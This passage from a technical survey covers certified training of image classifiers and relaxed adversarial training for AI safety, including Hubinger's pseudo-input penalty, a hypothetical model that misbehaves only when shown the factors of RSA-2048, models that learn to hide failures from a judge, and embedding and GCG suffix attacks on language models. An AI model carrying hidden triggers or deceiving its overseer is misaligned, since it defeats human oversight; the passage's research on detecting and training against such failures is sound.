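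### The losses of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

IBP has since become the basis of most certified training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) attributes this to IBP being differentiable and taking little compute. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) compare four versions in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

Plain IBP training minimises

κ · (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the IBP bound).

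At the start, the interval bounds are so wide that training on them is unstable. The original method therefore raised ε gradually to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data, while lowering κ from 1 to 0. Later work shortened this phase with better starting weights and an extra penalty.

CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the intermediate units but runs CROWN's backward pass for the final margin. It then moves gradually from this bound to the plain IBP bound:

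β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound), with β usually falling from 1 to 0.

Any such average is still a valid bound. On the small network, the CROWN-IBP bound is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. Halfway through the transition, the bound is −1 and the loss is 1.313.

SABR runs PGD first and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point PGD finds, with sides τ times as long as the allowed box's. If τ = 0.1 and PGD has found (1, 0.1), SABR moves the centre to (0.9, 0.1) so that the small box stays inside the allowed box. Within the small box, z1 is at most 1.2 and z2 at most 1.0, so the margin is at least 0.3 and the loss is 0.554.

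MTL-IBP keeps the full box but gives its loss only a small weight a:

(1 − a) · (loss at the attack) + a · (loss at the IBP bound).

With a = 0.1, this is 0.9 × 0.474 + 0.1 × 1.701 = 0.597 on the small network. The attack term still doesn't push the weight w from the previous example in either direction, so only the bound term pushes w down, even though its coefficient is just 0.1.

| Training loss on the small network | Margin used | Loss |
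|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| MTL-IBP, a = 0.1 | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.597 |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| IBP | −1.5 | 1.701 |

SABR and MTL-IBP no longer guarantee an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If PGD gets stuck at (−0.8, 0.1), SABR's loss is 0.079 and MTL-IBP's is 0.241, both below the true 0.474. The eventual certificates are still sound, because researchers run a complete verifier on the finished network. The training loss only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

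### The paradox of certified training

A tighter relaxation certifies more images on a given network, but it usually does not give a better training loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinary digit classifier by adding up the share of images the relaxation could certify over a range of perturbation sizes. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, at ε = 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for photographs.

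| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP without the move to IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

(hBox treats linear steps and stable units exactly, but like IBP, it bounds each unstable ReLU by a constant interval.) IBP also came first in three of the other four comparisons and was less than one percentage point behind in the fourth.

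hBox is never looser than IBP. Any network that IBP certifies on a given set of images, hBox certifies too, so the best possible network for hBox must do at least as well as the best possible one for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues state this as a theorem and conclude that gradient descent must be finding worse weights for the tighter relaxations. The theorem concerns certified accuracy itself, however, while training minimises a loss on the training examples. A difference in how well the networks carry over to new images could therefore also play a part.

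### Jumps and wiggles in the loss

The two yes-or-no columns in the table show the properties that Jovanović and colleagues use to explain the paradox. A relaxation is continuous if a tiny change in the weights can never make its bound jump. CROWN is not continuous because it switches the lower line of an unstable ReLU between slopes of 0 and 1.

Their example is a unit that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN chooses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, which is exact. Just above w = 0, it switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and its gradient is positive, so following the gradient to raise the bound increases w. Decreasing w to just below 0 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient at w = 0.1 doesn't reflect the jump at w = 0.

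hBox jumps when a unit becomes stable. Suppose the network subtracts two identical ReLUs, each computing ReLU(x + w). The true difference is always 0. While the units are unstable, hBox treats them as unrelated, and as w approaches 1 its lower bound falls to −2. At w = 1, the units are always active, hBox recognises that they cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is between jumps. If we shift the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient, IBP's bound is a piecewise linear function of δ. CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter divide by u − l at every unstable unit and multiply the resulting fractions across layers. With three hidden layers of 100 units each, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 18 million. Real networks need not reach this limit, but a function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient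 descent gets stuck. Jovanović and colleagues observed both the jumps and the high sensitivity during training on digits.

They then tried to repair the relaxations by generating all the combinations of suitable upper and lower lines for a ReLU, discarding the invalid and clearly inferior ones, and training with the rest. None did better than IBP, and fixing one property usually made another worse. For instance, always using slope 1 removes CROWN's switching but introduces a jump where a unit becomes inactive.

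Another experiment shows why no simple ranking by these properties works. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by up to ω before each ReLU. One version widened them by a constant amount, which kept the loss continuous. The others used sawtooth patterns, which were tighter but introduced jumps. At ω = 1.5, the continuous version certified 77.3% of digits, a version with few jumps certified 79.6%, and one with very frequent jumps certified 11.3%, about the same as guessing. A tighter bound can therefore make up for a few jumps, but many jumps can ruin training. Jovanović and colleagues say that the trade-off between tightness and continuity depends on the setting and is hard to quantify. The table doesn't support a simple ranking either, since Wong and Kolter's continuous relaxation and CROWN, which is discontinuous, did about equally well on digits.

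### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima cause the paradox, removing them should make it disappear. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tested this by averaging the loss over Gaussian noise added to the weights, whereas randomised smoothing, covered in the previous section, adds noise to the input. The paper proved that for losses that do not grow too fast, the average has no jumps, is infinitely differentiable and has shallower local optima. The noise has to be large enough to remove the bad optima but not so large that it flattens the good ones as well.

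Their first method, PGPE, evaluates the loss at 256 perturbed copies of the weights, in pairs on opposite sides of the current weights, and estimates the gradient from the differences in loss. The next table shows certified accuracy for a three-layer convolutional network. The same complete verifier checked every network, because certifying each with a different relaxation could have been unfair.

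| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| Digits, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| Photographs, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| Photographs, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

Smoothing reverses the order in every row, which supports the explanation, but part of the reversal happens because IBP gets worse. PGPE explores at most 128 directions in the space of weights at each step, so its gradient is crude and helps little when the loss was already well behaved. Smoothed CROWN beats ordinary IBP only at the two smaller perturbations, and at 8/255 on photographs, smoothing doesn't improve CROWN.

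A faster method, RGS, averages the ordinary gradient at two perturbed copies of the weights. On a five-layer network for photographs at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%, while MTL-IBP reached 53.81%. Even without smoothing, CROWN was well ahead of plain IBP (45.36%) on this network, so the paradox isn't universal. The theory doesn't predict where it appears. Sensitivity grows with depth, so one would expect CROWN to do worse on five layers than on three. RGS is also an odd choice for handling jumps, because averaging gradients near a jump still misses the jump. Balauca and colleagues concede that RGS does not provably recover the smoothed gradient when there are jumps. They also leave open whether jumps, roughness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

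Loose bounds are also faster to compute. The standard network for comparing these methods has seven layers, and training it on CROWN bounds takes too long. At 2/255, MTL-IBP reaches 63.24% certified accuracy with that network, while the best smoothed CROWN result, on a wide five-layer network, is 59.34%.

### How IBP training restricts a network

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) instead looks at what IBP does to the network. It introduces propagation tightness, the width of the smallest possible box divided by the width of the box that IBP computes. The tightness is 1 if the two boxes match and close to 0 if IBP's is far too large. In the small network with the adjustable weight w, the margin's true range has width 2, and the range IBP computes has width 2 + 2w. The tightness is therefore 1/(1 + w), which rises from 1/2 to 1 as training lowers w from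 1 to 0.

The paper finds that IBP training raises tightness in real networks too, by an amount that depends on the box size, and that this severely restricts the weights. The leading methods do better with wider networks but not with deeper ones. These findings fit the success of SABR and MTL-IBP, which restrict the network less by using a smaller box or a smaller weight on the bound. They don't by themselves explain the paradox, because a tighter relaxation should also need less restriction.

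*CTBENCH* (2024), a library for comparing certified training methods, tested whether less restriction means better certified accuracy. In one setting, networks with lower propagation tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. In other settings, networks with similar tightness had very different certified accuracy. Networks trained for larger perturbations consistently had much higher propagation tightness.

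Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks with IBP certificates can approximate any continuous function to any desired precision. Accurate networks with tight interval bounds therefore exist, at least for continuous functions, so the restriction doesn't come from what networks can represent. But the proof doesn't show that training will find one of a practical size.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

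Each of these methods has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos ran an automated search for each method, with three runs of 100 trials, and kept the settings that no other trial beat on both measures. The differences between old and new methods shrank. At a perturbation size of 2/255 on photographs, SABR was generally best for ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP was slightly better for the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods produced some of the settings that were kept, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among the networks with higher ordinary accuracy. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled since the first IBP methods.

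They also found that poor tuning had held back older methods. CROWN-IBP gained nearly six percentage points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier results. Some later work had dropped the gradual move from ordinary loss to certified loss, but this move proved important for good results.

Published figures in this field are probably somewhat too high, because many researchers choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the search for settings on photographs, using separate validation images, every method's results got worse.

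Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six image classifiers from the first section, on which α,β-CROWN sometimes ran out of time. Ladner and colleagues report their results on 10,000 test images each. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

| Data and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
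| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | seven layers | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wider | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Because 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, some of these comparisons remain open. At 2/255, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but if all the images that timed out are safe, its true robust accuracy is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the narrower one. At 8/255, less than 1.4% of the images timed out, so more verification time could hardly improve the results.

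In Kaulen and colleagues' comparison, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a time limit of 1,000 seconds and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The same networks came out best under both limits. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of waiting longer to certify a few more images.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

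A newer method, AD-CERT, replaces the attack half of MTL-IBP with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first train a teacher on PGD attacks. A student with the same architecture then learns to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on the unaltered ones. The full loss is

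(1 − a) · (mismatch between student and teacher) + a · (loss at the student's IBP bound),

where the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a fixed attack, its gradient is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label.

The soft labels give the student a finite target margin. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training pushes the margin up without limit. If the teacher assigns 80% to the correct class and 10% to another, the student's target margin between them is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes the loss smoother, though they do not measure smoothness directly.

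AD-CERT certified 65.08% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 64.41% for MTL-IBP in *CTBENCH*. Kaulen's MTL-IBP network in the table above certified more than either, 66.04%, and has higher ordinary accuracy than AD-CERT (83.54% against 79.21%). Careful tuning has therefore gained more than the new loss at this perturbation size. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.84%, slightly more than the 35.49% in the table.

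SortNet, an older method that doesn't use ReLUs, has the highest figure at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. Its architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to an input, so part of the certificate is built in before training starts.

The weight on the bound has to be small but not too small. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

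### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Comparing each student with its teacher shows how much certification reduces performance on a fixed architecture. The figures are for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

| ε | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD attacks (teacher) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
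| 2/255 | AD-CERT (student) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | PGD attacks (teacher) | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT (student) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

The zeros are rough estimates. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none of them. Ten images are too few to show that the true share is exactly zero.

At 8/255, the student loses almost 20 percentage points of ordinary accuracy and about 5 points under attack, but the verifier can certify nearly every image on which AutoAttack fails. The last two columns differ by only 0.85 points, so a better verifier could add almost nothing to this network's score. Improving the score further requires a training method that produces a more robust network that can still be verified.

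Adversarial training also benefits from larger networks. In Dvijotham and colleagues' 2018 comparison at ε = 0.03, a much larger network trained on attacks classified 45.8% of images correctly under PGD, compared with 31.9% for the small one. Its ordinary accuracy was also higher, at 87.3% compared with 61%. At ε = 8/255, the wider of Kaulen's two MTL-IBP networks had about half a percentage point more ordinary accuracy than the narrower one, but almost one point less certified accuracy.

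## Adversarial training without a written specification

Every method described so far relies on a formula for the margin, which a verifier can relax like any other layer of the network. Nobody has such a formula for the worst things a general AI system might do. If an assistant with access to a company's computers misled its users and then deleted the logs, an investigator would probably recognise this as unacceptable. But no engineer can list in advance every output that would be unacceptable in each situation, so a verifier has no formal property to check.

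In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an interview on an AI safety podcast, Ziegler credits Christiano with splitting the alignment problem into two parts. The first is oversight, which is hard because people often cannot tell whether an action was good and so do not know what to reward. The second is making sure that a system does not cause catastrophes, even rarely. Ziegler's research addressed the second part, using injuries in stories as a stand-in for catastrophes. Readers can usually tell whether a passage describes an injury, even though no formula defines it.

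Christiano wants to rule out malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something harmful, rather than all mistakes. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, uses Christiano's term "acceptable" for behaviour that meets this standard. A model that makes an honest mistake, or does nothing, is still acceptable. The standard has to be high enough that we would be happy with a model that always meets it and performs well on average, but low enough that meeting it doesn't make a hard task much harder.

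### A judge in place of a formula

In his 2018 post, Christiano wrote that the missing specification looked more like an unfixable problem than the complexity of verification did. He suggested three ways around it but considered none of them satisfactory on its own.

The first is to train a model of the human judge and use it as the specification. This model can be very slow because it runs only during verification, not when people use the system. Verification would then transfer the reliability of the slow model to a fast one. But somebody still has to show that the model of the judge is right.

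The second uses amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI models. If we have a trusted model of the person, we can combine it with trusted AI helpers to get a trusted model of the whole team. We can then verify a new AI model against this team model and use the new model as a helper in the next round. The first round still needs a specification. Christiano suggested starting with weaker models or a narrow range of questions, or replacing the person with an explicit set of reasoning rules.

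Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that passing guarantees from one model to the next was possible in theory but would take a lot of resources. Most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas a careful judge takes a long time to answer. Christiano replied that a slower specification should only somewhat increase the resources verification needs. Shah worried more about the number of queries, because a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more than training does, and the ratio would grow as the environment became more complex. Christiano answered that this depends on the property, and that verification might not add much work if every model has a close neighbour that satisfies the property, while the task itself takes up almost all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that the problem doesn't always arise.

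The work required also depends on whether the verifier has access to the judge's internals. Randomised smoothing needs only queries, but Cohen and colleagues used about 100,000 for each image. If a person took five minutes to judge each output, certifying one input would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Linear relaxations need no queries because they work on the formula itself. If the judge were a neural network, a verifier could in principle attach it to the end of the model and relax both together. The combined network would probably be much larger than any in the 2026 verification competition, and the certificate would prove only that this particular judge never objects.

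### Extending the judge to relaxed attacks

Christiano's third suggestion does not use a specification. A proof system makes the adversary's search easier by allowing relaxed attacks, and the specification determines which of them count as failures. Christiano proposes giving this role to a judge instead. The method is to take an external judge that recognises catastrophes, extend it to assess relaxed attacks as well, and build an adversary that searches for relaxed attacks the judge would classify as catastrophic. The model can then be trained on whatever the adversary finds, as in ordinary adversarial training.

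A formula can be extended to relaxed attacks with no effort. For example, the small network's margin formula gives −0.5 for the relaxed attack h1 = h2 = 1.5, even though no input produces it. A human judge who is used to reading requests and answers would not know how to judge such an attack, so someone has to choose relaxed attacks that the judge can interpret.

The advantage is that nobody has to write a specification and the adversary doesn't have to construct a real input. The disadvantage is that the result is no longer a proof. To certify a model this way, we would need to know that

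- every real failure corresponds to some relaxed attack that the judge would call a catastrophe, and
- no such relaxed attack exists for this model.

In a linear relaxation, the first holds because the triangle contains the whole graph of the ReLU, and a list of multipliers proves the second. With a judge, the evidence is its record on cases that people can check for the first, and a search that found nothing for the second. A search can get stuck, as PGD does on a quarter of the small network's inputs. Christiano wrote that the dual would have "a subtle statistical interpretation", but did not say what. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is small enough.

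### Descriptions instead of inputs

An adversary that has to produce complete inputs will probably always miss some failures. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. The 25th would take just over a year, and the 35th more than a thousand years. The world is much more complex than any training process, so it would eventually produce some failures the adversary missed.

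In a revised version of his post, "Worst-case guarantees", Christiano lets the adversary offer a pseudo-input, a description of a situation rather than a concrete input. For example, the adversary might offer "a request from 2030 in which a user gives the model control of a bank account" without writing the request itself. The judge then considers how the model would behave if it received such a request.

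Pseudo-inputs have to satisfy two conditions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

The first condition corresponds to tightness, because a loose relaxation contains attacks that even a safe model fails on, and the second corresponds to tractability. Allowing more descriptions makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. If the adversary may use only complete inputs, a model that is safe in reality meets the first condition automatically, but the search is as hard as before. If it may use any description, it can offer "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". This takes no searching, but no model can pass because the description assumes the failure. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X"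 but not a description that assumes the failure.

Certified training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs, which suggests that meeting the first condition can reduce performance. An AI system might likewise become less useful if it had to behave acceptably in many situations that could never arise.

### Weighting each description by its probability

While working at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, Hubinger turned this proposal into a training penalty. Let M be the model and Amp(M) an amplified overseer, which in the simplest case is a person who can consult M. In the first version of the penalty, Amp(M) proposes a pseudo-input α on which M seems particularly likely to recommend something unacceptable, then decides whether M is unacceptable on α. The penalty is 1 if Amp(M) decides that it is, and 0 otherwise.

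This version needs a precise rule about which descriptions to allow. It also gives an everyday situation the same weight as one that will almost certainly never happen. Hubinger therefore treats α as a condition that each input either meets or doesn't meet. If F means that M behaves unacceptably, the new penalty is

P(α) · P(F given α),

where Amp(M) estimates both probabilities for inputs that M will receive in deployment. The adversary looks for the α with the largest product.

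Suppose that 20% of the requests in deployment come from 2030 or later, and that 5% of those ask the model to transfer money. The model fails on half of these later transfer requests and on nothing else, so it fails on 0.5% of all requests. With exact probabilities, the penalties are:

| Description α | P(α) | P(F given α) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| any request | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| a request from 2030 or later | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
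| a transfer request from 2030 or later | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| one complete request on which the model fails | one in a billion | 100% | one in a billion |
| a request on which the model fails | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The product is the probability that α and F both occur, so it can't exceed the overall probability of failure. The two are equal whenever α covers all the failures, as a reader pointed out in correcting Hubinger's footnote, which requires α to match them exactly. An ordinary attack provides only a single complete input, which contributes very little to this probability.

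The last row is the kind of description Christiano had to forbid. It does no harm here, because if the model is safe, few or no inputs meet the description and the penalty is close to zero. But to work out P(α), the overseer has to know how often the model fails, which was the original question. Christiano had called building a good adversary the "most fundamental obstruction". Hubinger acknowledges that his version moves much of this difficulty from the adversary to the probability estimates rather than removing it.

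An overseer who knew the exact probabilities would not need an adversary, because "any request" already gives the right answer. In practice, an overseer might never guess the 0.5% in the first row but could easily notice the 50% in the third after looking at a few examples, so a good description helps the overseer see the problem. Hubinger adds that the penalty can serve as the adversary's training reward.

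A pseudo-input still serves as an attack in the sense of the first section. Each product is at most the true probability of failure, so a high product shows that the model is unsafe. A low penalty shows that the model is safe only if the overseer's estimates are accurate and the adversary has found a good enough description.

### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

Christiano's main example is a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody has published its two large prime factors. The model can check a proposed pair by multiplying them, but an adversary that has to write the triggering input must find the factors first, even if it understands exactly how the model works. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the model could start to fail.

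That may take a long time. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, Eric Lu, an engineer at the start-up Cognition, factored the 260-digit number RSA-260. RSA-2048 is more than twice as long, and the difficulty rises steeply with length.

Random testing wouldn't find this failure either. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in n tests and then handles m inputs in deployment. Hubinger starts from a uniform prior over how often the model behaves acceptably and calculates that the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

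m / (m + n + 1).

After a million successful tests, the risk of at least one failure is about 0.1% over a thousand uses and about 50% over a million. This assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. For the RSA-2048 model they don't, because the trigger never appears in a test.

The pseudo-input is a one-line description, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". If the overseer expects one in ten million inputs to meet this condition, and is almost certain that the model would then fail, the penalty is about one in ten million, or around a hundred failures in a billion uses. An ordinary adversary would find none of these failures, so training would have nothing to correct.

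An adversary can at least prove that the trigger exists, because mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime. Hubinger also considered a model that fails when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2019 nobody knew whether there was a proof. If the hypothesis had been false, no valid proof could have existed and the model would have been safe. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a machine-checkable proof on 20 November 2026. The proof, found with the AI model Claude, runs to 17 million lines of code. Other mathematicians announced the next day that several independent checkers had accepted it. The trigger was then known to exist, and anyone could use it.

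Hubinger's penalty can handle such cases because it requires only a probability, not a proof that the trigger exists. But probabilities of mathematical statements are not well defined in general, so he suggests asking the overseer to price a bet that pays one dollar if α and F are both true and refunds the stake if α is false. The fair price serves as P(F | α).

### Judging situations that nobody can produce

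The overseer cannot write an input containing the factors of RSA-2048 either, so it has to predict the model's behaviour without testing it. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible because the overseer only has to predict whether the model fails, and a condition the model cannot test shouldn't affect whether it fails. The overseer can also consult the model, so it should be able to identify every condition that the model can.

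The second point is weaker than the first, since a network might perform a computation that it can't describe when prompted. Hubinger himself concludes that the overseer would need to have more information about M than M has, which requires tools for understanding what happens inside a network. Researchers could inspect the finished model, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose an architecture that makes it so.

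The overseer doesn't have to catch an unsafe model failing if it starts out suspicious and keeps its estimate of P(F given α) high until it understands why the model is safe. This is like treating a verifier's "unknown" as a failure. The drawback is that the overseer must also be able to recognize a safe model as safe. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition and possibly the hardest, because the model must be safe, perform well and be transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its safety.

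A model can be safe without being verifiable, like the image classifiers that withstood most attacks but for which verifiers could produce almost no certificates. Certified training changes a network so that the verifier can certify it, and relaxed adversarial training would similarly have to produce models whose safety the overseer can verify.

If the judge is a trained model, it will have weaknesses too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that all current machine learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial attack, including some that outperform every human at a particular game, and that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. An adversary trained to find cases the judge labels catastrophic may mostly find false alarms, and a model trained to avoid being flagged may keep the failures that the judge misses.

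One reader of Hubinger's post similarly objected that training on the judge's verdicts could teach a model to hide its bad behaviour. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns. He answered that the judge only has to work until a model becomes deceptive, so the danger is ordinary overfitting to the judge rather than a model actively trying to fool it. He hoped to address this by having the judge enforce some simpler property that rules out deception and is easy to verify.

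This helps only if deception develops gradually enough for the judge to notice. Christiano was more cautious about training on failures that people find by looking inside a model. Repeated training of this kind might remove only the failures that people can understand. If researchers have doubts about their methods and find even one potential catastrophe, he would prefer that they treat it as a near miss and seriously rethink the project.

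### A model that helps to oversee itself

In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary, the judge and the probability estimates all come from Amp(M), so the overseer depends on the model it is checking. If M is unsafe, the outputs the overseer relies on may be unsafe too.

Hubinger points out that the scheme only has to work for the models that training passes through, not for every possible model. Keeping people involved should help, at least at first. One can also use an older version of the model, from when there was good reason to trust it, to oversee newer ones.

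Suppose a newer model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it can deceive the old overseer. Just before step 1,000, the old overseer looks for the first version of the newer model that behaves unacceptably. It checks the middle version, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. About ten checks are enough to find it, and training can then restart from just before the problem appeared, with a correction. The search assumes that once a model becomes unacceptable, later versions remain so. The 1,000 steps must also be a safe underestimate, and Hubinger gives no method for calculating one.

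A separate adversary would avoid part of the circularity, but then somebody has to make sure the adversary is safe. This might be easier if it had a very restricted task. Hubinger suggests training it purely as a theorem prover, so that it is never trained on data rich enough to teach it complex deceptive behaviour.

### Whether proposing a description is any easier

Another objection to the scheme is that finding a solution is usually harder than checking one. The RSA-2048 model only has to check whether its input contains the factors, while the adversary has to identify these factors as a possible trigger. There are endless other possible triggers, so guessing would be hopeless.

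The reply is that a model can react to a condition only if it contains a test for that condition. An adversary that can read the model's internal workings can find the test and write down the condition. This doesn't work if the test does not exist yet. Hubinger describes models that behave well only because they haven't thought through their situation or lack some piece of information. Such a model might become deceptive after more reasoning, and the adversary would have to predict this without a test to read.

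Christiano makes a related argument for studying the model's behaviour on ordinary training data. Gradient descent makes part of a network intelligent only if the network uses that part during training. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must rely on machinery that also runs on training data, where researchers can study it. Christiano warns that the argument is extremely subtle and easy to get wrong without more precision.

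Shah doubts that any of this can provide a guarantee. With enough extra information, an adversary might well find every failure, but it would be very hard to argue convincingly that it had. Transparency tools have the same limitation, since nobody can be sure that they reveal every failure in a form people can understand. Shah still supports research on both because they would catch some failures that other methods miss.

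An adversary might also be unable to recognise a model's check for the factors of RSA-2048, because deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general. The adversary could instead try to put the network into the internal state that the factors would have produced, and later experiments do attack language models through their internal activations. But if the check is hidden well enough, only a very large change to the network's state might trigger it.

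## Attacks on the internal activations of language models

Christiano proposed an early test of adversarial training on a task where no formula defines failure, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must not describe an injury to any character. A language model proposes sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejects those that seem to break this rule.

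Ziegler and colleagues trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of which contained an injury. They then attacked it in three rounds and added the resulting snippets to the training data. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, and the language model GPT-3 generated 12,514 paraphrases of such snippets. In the last round, contractors wrote another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

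With this tool, a contractor needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the original classifier missed, and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The injuries that classifiers still missed tended to be milder or only implied, though Redwood's researchers could still find direct ones. On about 100,000 ordinary snippets, every version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. Adversarial training made attacks harder to find but had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary text.

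### Searching numbers instead of words

Searching for an attack in text is slow, even for a computer. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a request. A gradient can suggest which token to replace, but there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so the attacker has to try each replacement. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard attack, searches for harmful suffixes this way.

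A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and every later layer computes further lists called activations. These numbers can change continuously, so PGD, the gradient attack on images, works on them directly. Such attacks are called relaxed because the adversary can reach embeddings and activations that no text produces. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) described embedding attacks as much more powerful than attacks through text, at least at the time.

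In the small network from the first section, an adversary that changes h1 and h2 directly cannot get stuck the way PGD on the inputs can, because increasing either activation lowers the margin 2.5 − h1 − h2.

Attacking embeddings greatly reduces the compute needed for adversarial training of language models. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model for each attack, while the embedding attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) needs 20. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the embedding attack, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

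### The training loop

Each training example contains a harmful request, a harmful reply and a safe reply, usually a refusal. Let e be the list of the request's embeddings. In Xhonneux and colleagues' method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), the loop is:

1. Take ten gradient steps to find changes δ that raise log p(harmful reply | e + δ), without moving any token's embedding further than ε.
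2. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to lower −log p(safe reply | e + δ) + log p(harmful reply | e + δ).
3. Also lower −log p(usual answer | ordinary request), with no attack, on a separate set of ordinary conversations.

The loss in step 2 is the negative of a margin,

m = log p(safe reply) − log p(harmful reply),

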